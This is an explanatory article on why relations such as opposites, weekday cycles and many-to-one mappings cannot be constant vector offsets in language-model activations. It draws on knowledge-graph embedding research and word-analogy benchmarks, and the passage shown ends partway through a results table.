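# Which relations between concepts cannot be constant vector offsets in a language model's activations

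## What does it mean for a relation to be a constant offset?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represent words and sentences as long lists of numbers. In some cases, adding the same list of numbers to the representation of any country gives roughly the representation of its capital. A relation that works this way is a constant offset. The idea goes back to a well-known example in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen", and it has influenced how researchers inspect and control language models ever since. The relations between opposites and between one day of the week and the next cannot be constant offsets, however good the model is, because of how those relations are structured.

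### From text to activations

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of the research on this subject uses.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it on. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step as a sum, which in words comes to this:

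new vector = old vector + attention outputs + feed-forward output

The attention outputs bring in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward output comes from a small network that processes each token separately. A token's activation at a given layer is the model's vector for that token at that layer, and activation space is the space these vectors lie in.

After the last layer, the model scores each word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Each word has its own output vector, and the model takes the dot product of that vector with the final activation by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The larger the dot product, the more likely the word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of word y after text x as proportional to exp(λ(x) ·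 γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector.

Older systems such as word2vec, from 2013, gave each word a single vector, but in a language model the activation for "bank" depends on the sentence around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, therefore treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context, and stress that a change of context moves different concepts in different directions. So "the activation of France" is ambiguous until we specify the surrounding text and the layer. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, do this by putting the same phrase in front of every word ("She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece") and taking the activation at the last token.

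### Arrows between concepts

Adding two vectors means adding them number by number, so (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4). Subtracting one point from another gives the arrow from the first to the second. Researchers usually compare two arrows by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the cosine.

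Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (5, 2) and queen at (5, 4). The offset from man to woman is (0, 2). Adding it to king gives (5, 4), which is queen, so the four points form a parallelogram.

Countries and capitals can follow the same pattern. If France is at (2, 1) and Paris at (3, 4), Japan at (6, 2) and Tokyo at (7, 5), and Kenya at (4, 0) and Nairobi at (5, 3), then adding (1, 3) to any of these countries gives its capital. In mathematics, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, here (France, Paris), (Japan, Tokyo) and so on. It is a constant offset if there is one vector v such that y = x + v for every pair (x, y). *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (Dai, 2020) states the same condition without naming v, requiring that b − a = d − c for any two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) in the relation.

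A model's vectors hardly ever meet this condition exactly, so researchers test for something looser. Feucht and colleagues compute Athens − Greece + China and count a success if Beijing is closer to the result than any other candidate word. This test can succeed even when the offset isn't constant. If Nairobi moves to (4, 3), the arrow from Kenya becomes (0, 3), which no longer matches the other arrows. But Kenya plus the old arrow is (5, 3), which is still closer to Nairobi than to Paris or Tokyo, so the test would count a success. Park and colleagues' definition instead lets the arrows differ in length, as long as they point the same way.

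### Directions, steering vectors and probes

The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture from pairs of words to concepts in general. According to the hypothesis, models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. For example, one direction would encode whether a text is in French, and another whether it is about a man or a woman.

Researchers disagree about how strong a claim the hypothesis makes. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, from a weak version, that some features do. They object that the weak version is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. They propose that each claim specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

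The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the idea that each concept occupies a single line from the idea that concepts combine by addition and that a concept has a longer vector when it is more strongly present. He considers the second idea the deeper one. A concept that needs a plane can still behave additively, so evidence that a concept takes up more than one dimension counts against the first reading of the hypothesis but not necessarily the second.

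If a concept does have a direction, then pushing activations along it ought to change what the model writes. A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to activations for this purpose. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use the common recipe, an average difference between two sets of examples:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

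Here a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes prompt xᵢ followed by an answer that shows the behaviour, a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) is the activation for the same prompt followed by one that does not, and N is the number of prompts. If the behaviour is honesty, a prompt might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. While the model generates new text, the experimenter adds λs to its activations at that layer, where the number λ sets how strongly s is added.

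Any set of differences has an average, even if the differences point in different directions. The differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (5, 0) average to (3, 0), and all three point roughly in that direction. The differences (4, 0), (−3, 3) and (2, −3) average to (1, 0), even though (−3, 3) points mostly in the opposite direction. Directional agreement measures how closely the individual differences point the same way as their average. A constant offset is the extreme case in which all the differences are identical.

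A linear probe measures an activation without changing it. It is a classifier with a list of weights w and a threshold term b, which researchers fit on labelled examples. It assigns an activation h to one group if w · h + b is above zero and to the other group if not. The boundary between the groups is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent of a plane in 4,096.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that w and s are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. A change of units shows why: it affects them in opposite ways. If we double the first number of every activation, an offset of (1, 3) becomes (2, 3), because the points have moved apart. A probe with weights (2, 1) has to become (1, 1) to give the same scores as before.

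The best vector for detecting a feature can also point in a different direction from the vector that the feature adds. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and happiness adds (1, 1). Weights of (1, 0) would make a poor cat detector, since happy texts without cats would also score 1. Weights of (1, −1) work perfectly, because texts with a cat score 1 whether or not they are happy, and happy texts without cats score 0.

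### Three claims that are easily confused

With these definitions it is possible to pull apart three claims that often travel together under the word "linear".

A relation is a constant offset if its items and their partners are points in the same space and adding one fixed vector to any item gives its partner. The standard example is the relation between a country and its capital. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes something close to this in GPT-2 Medium, an early, small language model, where an update that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" can also turn "China" into "Beijing".

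The readout claim is that a linear probe can detect a property, which it can do if a flat boundary separates two groups. For example, three favourable film reviews might have activations at (2, 5), (1, −3) and (3, 0), and three unfavourable ones at (−1, −4), (−2, 4) and (−3, 1). A probe that looks only at the sign of the first number sorts all six correctly. If we pair the reviews in order, the arrows from unfavourable to favourable are (3, 9), (3, −7) and (6, −1), which all point to the right but otherwise have little in common. A successful probe also does not establish that the model uses the property. Lee and colleagues stress that information can be available in an activation without affecting the output, and that only an intervention can settle whether it does.

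The trigger claim is that adding a vector at one layer makes later layers carry out a computation. Task vectors are the clearest example. To make one, Todd and colleagues start from prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites. In the simplest version, they average the activation at the last token of these prompts. They then add the result at the same layer while the model processes a new word without examples, aiming to make it give that word's opposite. Todd and colleagues call their refined version a function vector, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses that name for both versions. In Todd and colleagues' account, the vector triggers a procedure that the rest of the network already contains, rather than performing the task itself.

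A toy model shows how the offset claim can fail while the readout claim and the trigger claim both hold. Let the first number of an activation stand for the word, with 1 for "big" and −1 for "small". Let the second stand for the task, with 0 for "repeat the word" and 1 for "give its opposite". A later layer computes

output = first number × (1 − 2 × second number)

The activation for "big" is (1, 0), and the output is 1, meaning "big". Adding the vector (0, 1) changes the activation to (1, 1), for which the output is −1, meaning "small". Adding the same vector to the activation for "small", (−1, 0), gives an output of 1, or "big". The same vector works in both directions because the later layer uses the product of the two numbers. A probe with weights (1, 0) tells the two words apart without error, but no single vector takes each word's activation to that of its opposite. Getting from "big"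 to "small" requires adding (−2, 0), and the reverse requires adding (2, 0).

These claims have to be kept separate to see what follows when a relation is not a constant offset. Even if opposites cannot be a constant offset, a probe might still distinguish negated sentences from affirmative ones, and some vector might still make a model negate what it was about to write. Conversely, a probe that separates honest from deceptive text does not show that the same offset leads from each honest statement to a deceptive counterpart.

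Park and colleagues proved that, for certain concepts and with a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles, a single vector can describe the difference between the words in each pair and serve as both a probe and a steering vector. However, the theorem assumes a concept with two values whose word pairs already differ along a shared direction, so it doesn't apply to relations whose pairs do not. It also applies only to the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas probes and steering vectors often work best in the middle of the network.

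### Relations that loop, merge or nest

Whether a relation could be a constant offset depends a good deal on its shape, and four shapes deserve names.

Swapping upper and lower case turns "a" into "A", and swapping again turns "A" back into "a". A mapping that undoes itself is called an involution. Taking the opposite of a word works the same way, at least in simple cases such as "hot" and "cold".

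"Next weekday" is a cyclic relation because applying it seven times to Monday gives Monday again. "Next month" is also cyclic, returning to the starting month after twelve steps. Dai proved that cyclic relations cannot be constant offsets.

"Is a city in" sends Lyon, Marseille and Toulouse all to France. Different items share one answer, which makes the relation many-to-one.

"Is a kind of" is a hierarchical relation, which means it arranges items in levels. A poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, and many other kinds branch off at each level.

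The relation from country to capital has none of these complications. Each country in the usual examples has a different capital, and the relation doesn't apply again to a city such as Paris.

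## Which relations can no constant offset represent?

Adding a constant vector v cannot turn every word into its opposite. If it did, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, so hot + 2v = hot and v = 0. Hot and cold would then be the same point. More training data or more dimensions would not help, since the argument relies only on the rules of addition.

The proofs for the other shapes are just as short. They assume that different items have different points, and that an item has the same point whether it comes first or second in a pair.

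If a constant offset v represented "next day of the week", adding it seven times would take Monday back to Monday, so 7v = 0 and v = 0. Any cycle of n steps likewise gives nv = 0, so v = 0.

A constant offset v cannot represent the relation "is a city in" if different cities have different vectors. If Lyon + v = France and Marseille + v = France, then Lyon and Marseille have the same vector. The reverse relation, "contains the city", has the same problem, because France + v would have to equal both Lyon and Marseille.

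"Is a kind of" is transitive. Because a dog is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal, a dog is a kind of animal. If a constant offset v represented this relation, the two links through mammal would put animal at dog + 2v, while the direct link would put it at dog + v. So 2v = v, and v = 0. Counting only the links between neighbouring levels excludes (dog, animal) and avoids this problem, but cat and dog still both lead to mammal, so they must have the same vector, as Lyon and Marseille did.

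### Only separate chains survive

A relation can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each item and an arrow from the first item of each pair to the second. The proofs rule out two arrows that leave the same dot, two arrows that arrive at the same dot, and any path of arrows that leads back to its start. Only relations made of separate chains remain. The letters of the alphabet form one chain from A to Z, while countries and their capitals form many chains of one arrow each.

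Any set of separate chains can have an exact offset. Suppose each chain has its own height and its items are one unit apart, so that France is at (1, 1) and Paris at (2, 1), while Japan is at (1, 2) and Tokyo at (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) then moves each item to the next one in its chain. So when distinct items have distinct points, a relation can be an exact constant offset if and only if its arrows form separate chains. The one exception is the identity relation, which pairs each item with itself and has an offset of zero.

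This result is about what is possible, and a trained model may still place the points differently. It also depends on which pairs we include. South Africa has three capitals, so "has capital" is a set of chains only if we pick one. Weekdays form a chain if we leave out the step from Sunday to Monday.

### Dai's theorem and relations that combine

Dai considered families of relations, including those formed by applying one relation repeatedly. Applying "next weekday" twice gives "two days later", and applying it seven times gives "seven days later", which is "the same day". If relations are vectors, applying one after another adds their vectors. So if "next weekday" is v, "two days later" must be 2v, and "the same day" must be both 7v and zero.

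The order of a relation is the number of times we must apply it to return everything to where it started. It is 7 for "next day of the week", 12 for "next month", 24 for "next hour" and 2 for "antonym". Dai proved that if a family contains a relation whose order is finite and greater than 1, no choice of real or complex vectors gives every relation in the family a different offset. For weekdays, all seven relations get the zero vector, so "tomorrow" and "the day after tomorrow" cannot be told apart.

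The proof works for vectors of real or complex numbers. It fails in arithmetic modulo 7, where 7 counts as 0, because seven copies of any vector add up to zero. A language model's activations are vectors of real numbers, so the proof applies to them.

Dai also applied the theorem to word2vec, whose vectors roughly record the logarithm of how likely other words are to appear nearby. Adding a fixed vector to a word's vector therefore multiplies the probability of each nearby word by a fixed factor. Suppose the same offset led from each day to the next. If "meeting" were twice as likely near "Tuesday" as near "Monday", it would have to be twice as likely again near "Wednesday". After seven steps, "meeting" would have to be 128 times as likely near "Monday" as it actually is, which is impossible.

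Vector addition also gives the same result in any order. Dai gives the example of travelling on a globe, where going ten miles east and then ten miles north leads to a different place from going ten miles north and then ten miles east. *NagE* (Yang, Sha and Hong, 2020) uses family relationships. A person's mother's father is not their father's mother, but person + m + f and person + f + m are the same point. This can happen even when "mother" and "father" each form separate chains within the family in question, so a relation that passes the chain test on its own may still fail when represented alongside others.

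Two relations also can't have different constant offsets if one implies the other. Everyone's father is one of their parents, so the offset for "parent" would have to lead from each person to their father, just as the offset for "father" does, which makes the two offsets identical. *BoxE* (2020) makes this point about models that represent relations as additions, which can capture an implication only by treating the two relations as the same.

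### Would a shared direction be enough?

Requiring every offset to have the same length may be too strict. Park and colleagues' definition requires only that the offsets point in the same direction, so y = x + cv, where c is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair.

Many-to-one relations become possible if the offsets share a direction but can differ in length. On a number line, Lyon could be at 1, Marseille at 2 and France at 5. Transitive chains also become possible, for example with dog at 1, mammal at 2 and animal at 3. Opposites and cycles remain impossible, because positive steps in one direction never add up to zero. For a finite set of items, a shared direction is possible exactly when following the relation from item to item never leads back to the starting item.

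However, this relaxation puts all items that are connected to each other, even indirectly, on one line, because every arrow runs along v. The arrow from Lyon to Marseille now points the same way as the arrow from Lyon to France, so direction alone would wrongly imply that Lyon is a city in Marseille. The problem is worse for "is a kind of" because, if everything is ultimately a kind of thing, dogs, tulips and hammers all lie on a single line, and the other 4,095 dimensions cannot help tell them apart.

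We could relax the condition further by letting c be negative, so that the arrows must be parallel but can point in opposite directions. This allows opposites to be represented. For example, hot and cold can be at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and wet and dry at (2, 4) and (−2, 4), which makes all four arrows horizontal. Taking the opposite twice gives the zero vector, which has no line, so "opposite" and "same word" remain distinct. Lines still fail for cycles of three or more steps, because "tomorrow" and "the day after tomorrow" would have the same line. Dai remarks that replacing vectors with directions or lines does not rescue cyclic relations, which is right except when lines are used for antonyms.

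The relaxed condition excludes nothing by itself, since putting every item on one line always satisfies it. It is informative for opposites only because they come in pairs, and each pair can have its own line. Synonyms break this pairing because an antonym of a word is also an antonym of the word's synonyms, as Ali, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings*. Good, bad and evil would therefore all have to be on one line, so bad and evil would differ along the same line as opposites do, even though they are synonyms.

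A line also doesn't determine which way to move along it. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) splits a relation such as "spouse" into two vectors, one for each direction, because a single vector cannot point both ways. To get from a word to its opposite, a system that uses such a line has to work out which end the word is on and choose the sign accordingly. A constant offset cannot do this because it adds the same vector to every input.

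### Would a separate point for each role help?

The proofs for opposites and cycles use the same vector for "cold" whether it is the starting word or the answer. A language model need not do this, since its activation for a word in a prompt and its output vector for that word are different vectors. With separate input and output vectors, hot(in) + v = cold(out) and cold(in) + v = hot(out) can both be true.

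But v contributes very little here, because we can set it to zero and put each output point on top of the input point of the opposite word. The arrangement of the points then contains the whole relation, and a different relation would need a different arrangement. Using separate input and output points doesn't help with many-to-one relations, because Lyon(in) and Marseille(in) still have to coincide.

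A less arbitrary version makes each item's second point a mirror image of its first. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* (Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this with complex numbers in a model called TransComplEx, where the item plus the offset has to equal the mirror image of the answer. For example, suppose the mirror flips the sign of the second coordinate, and two opposites are at (1, 2) and (1, 1). Adding (0, −3) to the first gives (1, −1), the mirror image of the second. Adding it to the second gives (1, −2), the mirror image of the first. The same vector works in both directions, but only because a reflection follows the addition.

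### How close can an approximate offset come?

A model's vectors never fit a constant offset exactly, so it matters how large the errors have to be. The smallest possible error is very different for cycles and for many-to-one relations.

The vectors from each point in a cycle to the next add up to zero, because the terms in (Tuesday − Monday) + (Wednesday − Tuesday) + … + (Monday − Sunday) cancel. Their average is therefore also zero, however the points are arranged. This average is the constant offset with the smallest average squared error, so the best constant offset for "next day" is the zero vector, which leaves each day where it is. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the resulting error is 2 sin(180°/7), or about 0.87, for every day.

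The average arrow can be zero even when one offset is right for most pairs. Suppose the days of the week sit at 1 to 7 on a number line. An offset of 1 is then exactly right for six of the seven pairs, so it would score 86% on a test that counts correct answers. The arrow from Sunday at 7 to Monday at 1 is −6, which cancels the other six and makes the average zero.

Even the weaker requirement that x + v be closer to the correct answer than to x cannot hold for every item in a cycle. Let u be the arrow from x to the correct answer. Then x + v is at distance |v| from x and |v − u| from the answer, so it is closer to the answer only if |u|² < 2(u · v). If this inequality held for every item, it would also hold when summed over the cycle. But the left side of the sum is positive, and the right side is the dot product of 2v with the sum of the arrows, which is zero because the cycle ends where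 it began. So for at least one item, x + v is no closer to the correct answer than to x.

Nayyeri and colleagues argue that earlier impossibility proofs are inaccurate because they require zero error, whereas a model in practice can accept any pair whose error is below some threshold. They show that an offset r can then represent a two-way relation if the error is larger than the length of r. For example, suppose hot is at (0, 0), cold is at (1, 0) and r is (0, 1). Both hot + r and cold + r miss their targets by 1.41, so both pairs fall within a threshold of 1.5. But hot + r is only 1 away from hot, so hot also counts as its own opposite under that threshold, and it would rank ahead of cold in a list of candidates. Nayyeri and colleagues are therefore right about thresholds, but their argument does not provide an offset that finds opposites.

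Ali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the size of the errors. If hot + r misses cold by ε₁ and cold + r misses hot by ε₂, then ε₁ + ε₂ = 2r. Both errors can be small only if r is small, and a very short r is hard to tell apart from the vectors of other relations.

With a many-to-one relation, the error depends on how spread out the inputs are. If Lyon is at (1, 0), Marseille at (3, 0), Toulouse at (2, 3) and France at (5, 5), the best offset is (3, 4), the arrow from the cities' average, (2, 1), to France. Adding it to each city misses France by 1.41, 1.41 and 2, the distances of the three cities from their average. Moving France changes the offset but not these errors. If the cities were ten times closer together, the errors would be ten times smaller. "Is a city in" would therefore be close to a constant offset if each country's cities formed a tight cluster and every country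 were in the same position relative to its cluster. No arrangement of the weekdays would bring their relation similarly close to a constant offset.

A constant offset can represent a transitive relation only partly. If dog, mammal and animal sit one unit apart on a line, the arrows from dog to mammal, mammal to animal, and dog to animal have lengths 1, 1 and 2. The best single step is their average, 1.33, which points in the right direction but matches none of the three lengths.

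### Operations that do fit

For most of these relations, there is an operation almost as simple as addition that does the job.

| Relation | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Reflection | Flipping the first sign takes (3, 1) to (−3, 1) and back |
| Cycle of n steps | Rotation by 360/n degrees | Seven turns of 51.4° make a full circle |
| Many items, one answer | A matrix that discards information | Setting the second number to 0 takes (5, 1) and (5, 2) to (5, 0) |
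| One item, many answers | A region | Every point within distance 1 of (4, 0) counts as an answer |
| Kinds inside kinds | Nested regions | The disc for dogs lies inside the disc for mammals |
| Relations whose order matters | Matrices whose product depends on order | A reflection followed by a quarter turn differs from a quarter turn followed by a reflection |

Reflections, rotations and projections multiply a vector by a matrix. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds another vector, and a constant offset is the special case in which the matrix leaves the vector unchanged. Dai suggests invertible matrices, whose effect another matrix can undo, for relations that form a group, including those between weekdays and between antonyms. For a cycle of k steps, he needs only one complex number, e^(2πi/k), because multiplying by it rotates the plane by 1/k of a full turn. Language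 models do arrange weekdays in circles.

An invertible matrix cannot represent a many-to-one relation, because it sends different points to different points. Mapping both Lyon and Marseille to France takes a matrix that discards whatever distinguishes the two cities. No function, whether a matrix or a whole neural network, can give two outputs for one input. "Is a kind of" requires this, since dog has to lead to both mammal and animal. The relation therefore has to become a test on pairs, such as whether one region contains another. Containment is automatically transitive, so if the dog region is inside the mammal region and the mammal region is inside the animal region, then the dog region is inside the animal region.

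### The same discoveries in knowledge graphs

Knowledge graph researchers encountered these limits in the 2010s. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples, such as (Lyon, is a city in, France). To predict missing facts, researchers train a vector for each item and an operation for each relation.

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which trains vectors so that item + relation ≈ answer. The method was inspired mainly by hierarchies and secondarily by word2vec's country–capital offsets. In a drawing of a family tree, the step from parent to child is always one level down, and siblings are close together. But if the offset from parent to child were exact, siblings would all have the same vector.

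A year later, in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that TransE gives the same vector to both items in a two-way pair and to all the inputs of a many-to-one relation. They attributed this to each item having the same vector in every relation. Their model, TransH, first projects the items onto a flat surface specific to the relation, then adds a vector. This lets Lyon and Marseille differ in the direction that the projection removes.

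Projecting concepts onto a flat surface solves the problem for many-to-one relations but not for opposites. The earlier proof still applies on that surface, so the offset is zero, hot and cold have the same projection, and hot counts as its own opposite. More generally, *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (2018) reports that Kazemi and Poole proved that if a translation-based model relates every item in a set to itself, the relation must also be symmetric and transitive on that set.

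*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) replaces addition with rotation. The model groups a vector's numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates each point by an angle that depends on the relation. Two-way relations need angles of 0° or 180°, and reversing a relation means rotating back by the same angles. In a model trained on data from the dictionary database WordNet, the angles for "similar to" were all close to 0° or 180°, while the angles for "is a kind of" showed no such pattern.

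RotatE's gains over TransE were largest on relations that addition handles poorly. On a WordNet benchmark full of two-way relations, RotatE had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.476, against 0.226 for TransE. (This score is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) The TransE figure comes from earlier work with a different training method, so rotation may not explain the whole gap. When Sun and colleagues trained both models in the same way on general facts, with many relations that combine but few reversed duplicates, RotatE scored 0.338 and TransE 0.332.

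Rotations also have trouble with transitive relations. Cai (2019), in *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, considers models in which relations are elements of a group, so every operation can be undone. If a relation g is transitive, applying it twice must give the same result as applying it once, so g · g = g. Undoing one g on each side leaves g equal to the operation that does nothing. The same argument shows that an offset with 2v = v must be zero, and it applies to rotations as well. Cai also calls such models too rigid for many-to-one relations.

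RotatE's rotations can't represent the order in which relations are applied either, because rotations within separate planes give the same result in any order. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) combines rotations with reflections to distinguish a parent's spouse from a spouse's parent. Yang and colleagues use rotations in three dimensions, where the order of two rotations about different axes matters.

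*Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that represent each category in a hierarchy as a region (a ball, box or cone) and "is a kind of" as containment of one region in another. Some of these methods still represent other relations as vectors. EmEL++, for example, combines two relations by adding their vectors. "Is part of" is transitive, so its vector r would have to satisfy r + r = r, which is true only if r is zero.

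Despite these limits, TransE ranked the correct answer among its top ten guesses 47.1% of the time in Bordes and colleagues' tests on facts from the database Freebase. The rate for RESCAL, a rival model with a full matrix for each relation, was 44.1%, with about a hundred times as many trained parameters. For many-to-one relations, TransE's success rate was 66.7% when it had to find the single answer and 18.2% when it had to find one of the many inputs. It did fairly well at tasks like finding a city's country, as we would expect if the cities of a country form a fairly tight cluster.

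Conversely, a model may be able to represent a relation and still fail to learn it. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) describes HolE, a model that can represent any consistent set of facts with the right vectors. When Meilicke and colleagues tested it on the two-way relations in a Freebase dataset, it performed surprisingly badly.

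## What did tests on word vectors find?

The proofs rule out constant offsets for opposites, cycles and many-to-one relations, but they don't show how well an offset fits the remaining relations. Researchers tried to measure this with word analogy questions, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google popularized in 2013 along with word2vec. The questions became a standard test of word vectors, but later work showed that many of them can be answered correctly using vectors that don't have constant offsets.

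### How the analogy test works

A question consists of a pair of related words and the first word of a second pair, such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, calls these words a, a* and b. The test has four steps:

1. Compute a* − a + b, which here is debugging − debug + scream.
2. Find the cosine between the result and every word in the vocabulary.
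3. Remove a, a* and b from the list of candidates.
4. Return the word with the highest cosine, and count a success if it is the expected answer, b* ("screaming").

The test rarely finds the right word without the third step. When Linzen kept the input words as candidates, the closest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

Removing the input words from the candidates creates a different problem, because the correct answer, b*, may simply be the closest word left. Suppose scream is at (10, 0), screaming at (10, 2) and whisper at (6, 8). If the offset from debug to debugging is (0, 2), adding it to scream gives screaming exactly. The opposite offset, (0, −2), gives (10, −2), but screaming is still the closest remaining candidate. So the score depends both on whether the offsets are consistent and on whether related words are close together.

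Linzen measured the second effect with baselines that ignore the offset or reverse it. On plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of b was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Across all 14 relations in Mikolov and colleagues' test set, the offset method scored 60% on one set of vectors, against 24% for the nearest neighbour. The offset therefore improved accuracy overall, but it contributed much less on plurals than the raw score suggested.

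Linzen also reversed the questions. If adding one vector to any city gives its state, subtracting that vector from the state should give the city, so a constant offset should work equally well in both directions. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and the changes had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the nearest-neighbour baseline. The largest fall was for US cities, from 69% for city to state to 17% for state to city. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing a state, which makes their offsets unlikely to match. The scoring must also contribute, since "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" has many good answers and the test accepts only one. Accuracy on capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country in the list has one capital, so many-to-one relations cannot fully explain the falls.

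Researchers disagree about why b ranks first when it is allowed as an answer. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, infer that the offset is usually too small to move b to another word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves. In their account, b remains the closest word because the offset taken from the other word pair moves it a long way, but not towards any particular word.

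### A harder set of questions

Mikolov and colleagues' questions were also a narrow sample. More than half of those about meaning concerned countries and capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into nearly 100,000 questions.

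The relations fall into four classes, with ten relations in each. Inflectional relations link grammatical forms of the same word, such as student → students. Derivational relations link a word to another word built from it, such as able → unable and create → recreate. Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, such as Athens → Greece and dog → bark. Lexicographic relations hold between meanings, and include kinds (cat → feline), parts (car → engine), synonyms (sofa → couch) and antonyms (up → down).

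GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 80.4% on the older questions and 28.5% on BATS. Inflection was by far the easiest class. Derivation was unexpectedly hard, and scores on most lexicographic relations were very low.

### Measuring the offsets directly

Fournier and colleagues showed what the analogy score consists of. Write o_a for the offset a* − a, and o_b for b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

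(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The first term measures how similar b and b* are, and it was the largest in word2vec. Only the second term compares the two offsets, and it was nearly always smaller. The third does not depend on the correct answer.

They proposed two measures based only on offsets. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs in the same relation. It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in random directions.

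A high concentration, meaning that the offsets are nearly parallel, may show only that countries are in one region and capitals in another. If France is at (0, 0), Japan at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 0) and Tokyo at (10, 1), both correct offsets are (10, 0). But the wrong pairs, France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris, also have nearly parallel offsets, (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98.

The pairing consistency score corrects for this. It compares the cosines between true offsets with the cosines between offsets from shuffled pairs, such as France–London and China–Ottawa. The score is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set. Chance is 0.5, and 1 means that the true offsets are always more parallel. For word2vec, Fournier and colleagues found:

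| Class | Offset concentration | Concentration of shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection clearly has a shared direction, but its concentration of 0.295 is far from what a constant offset would give. The encyclopedic relations look more regular than derivation on the first measure, but shuffled pairs do almost as well, so most of that regularity comes from the regions the two sets of words occupy and very little from matching each item to its own partner. The lexicographic relations are close to chance on pairing and have almost no common direction. When Fournier and colleagues repeated the test on five other sets of vectors, pairing consistency for these relations never exceeded 0.552.

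The concentration score also has an exact link to directional agreement. For N pairs, the average cosine between the individual offsets (scaled to equal length) and their mean direction is

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × concentration)

An average offset always looks somewhat representative of the pairs used to compute it, because each pair's offset is part of the average. The effect is stronger with fewer pairs. With 50 pairs, offsets with a concentration of zero still have an agreement of 0.14 with their average. A concentration of 0.031 gives an agreement of 0.22, and 0.295 gives 0.56.

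### Vectors from large models

Two papers tested whether larger models do better. *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Karmaker Santu, 2024) ran BATS on vectors from three large models, and *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to seven. The results are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. The table shows some of Mahajan and colleagues' accuracy figures for the standard test. ADA-002 is an OpenAI model built to produce vectors for comparing texts, and the last column is a baseline that picks the word most similar to a single word from the question.

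| Class | word2vec | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | ADA-002 | ADA-002, similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 77.5% | 23.0% | 7.9% | 76.1% | 27.6% |
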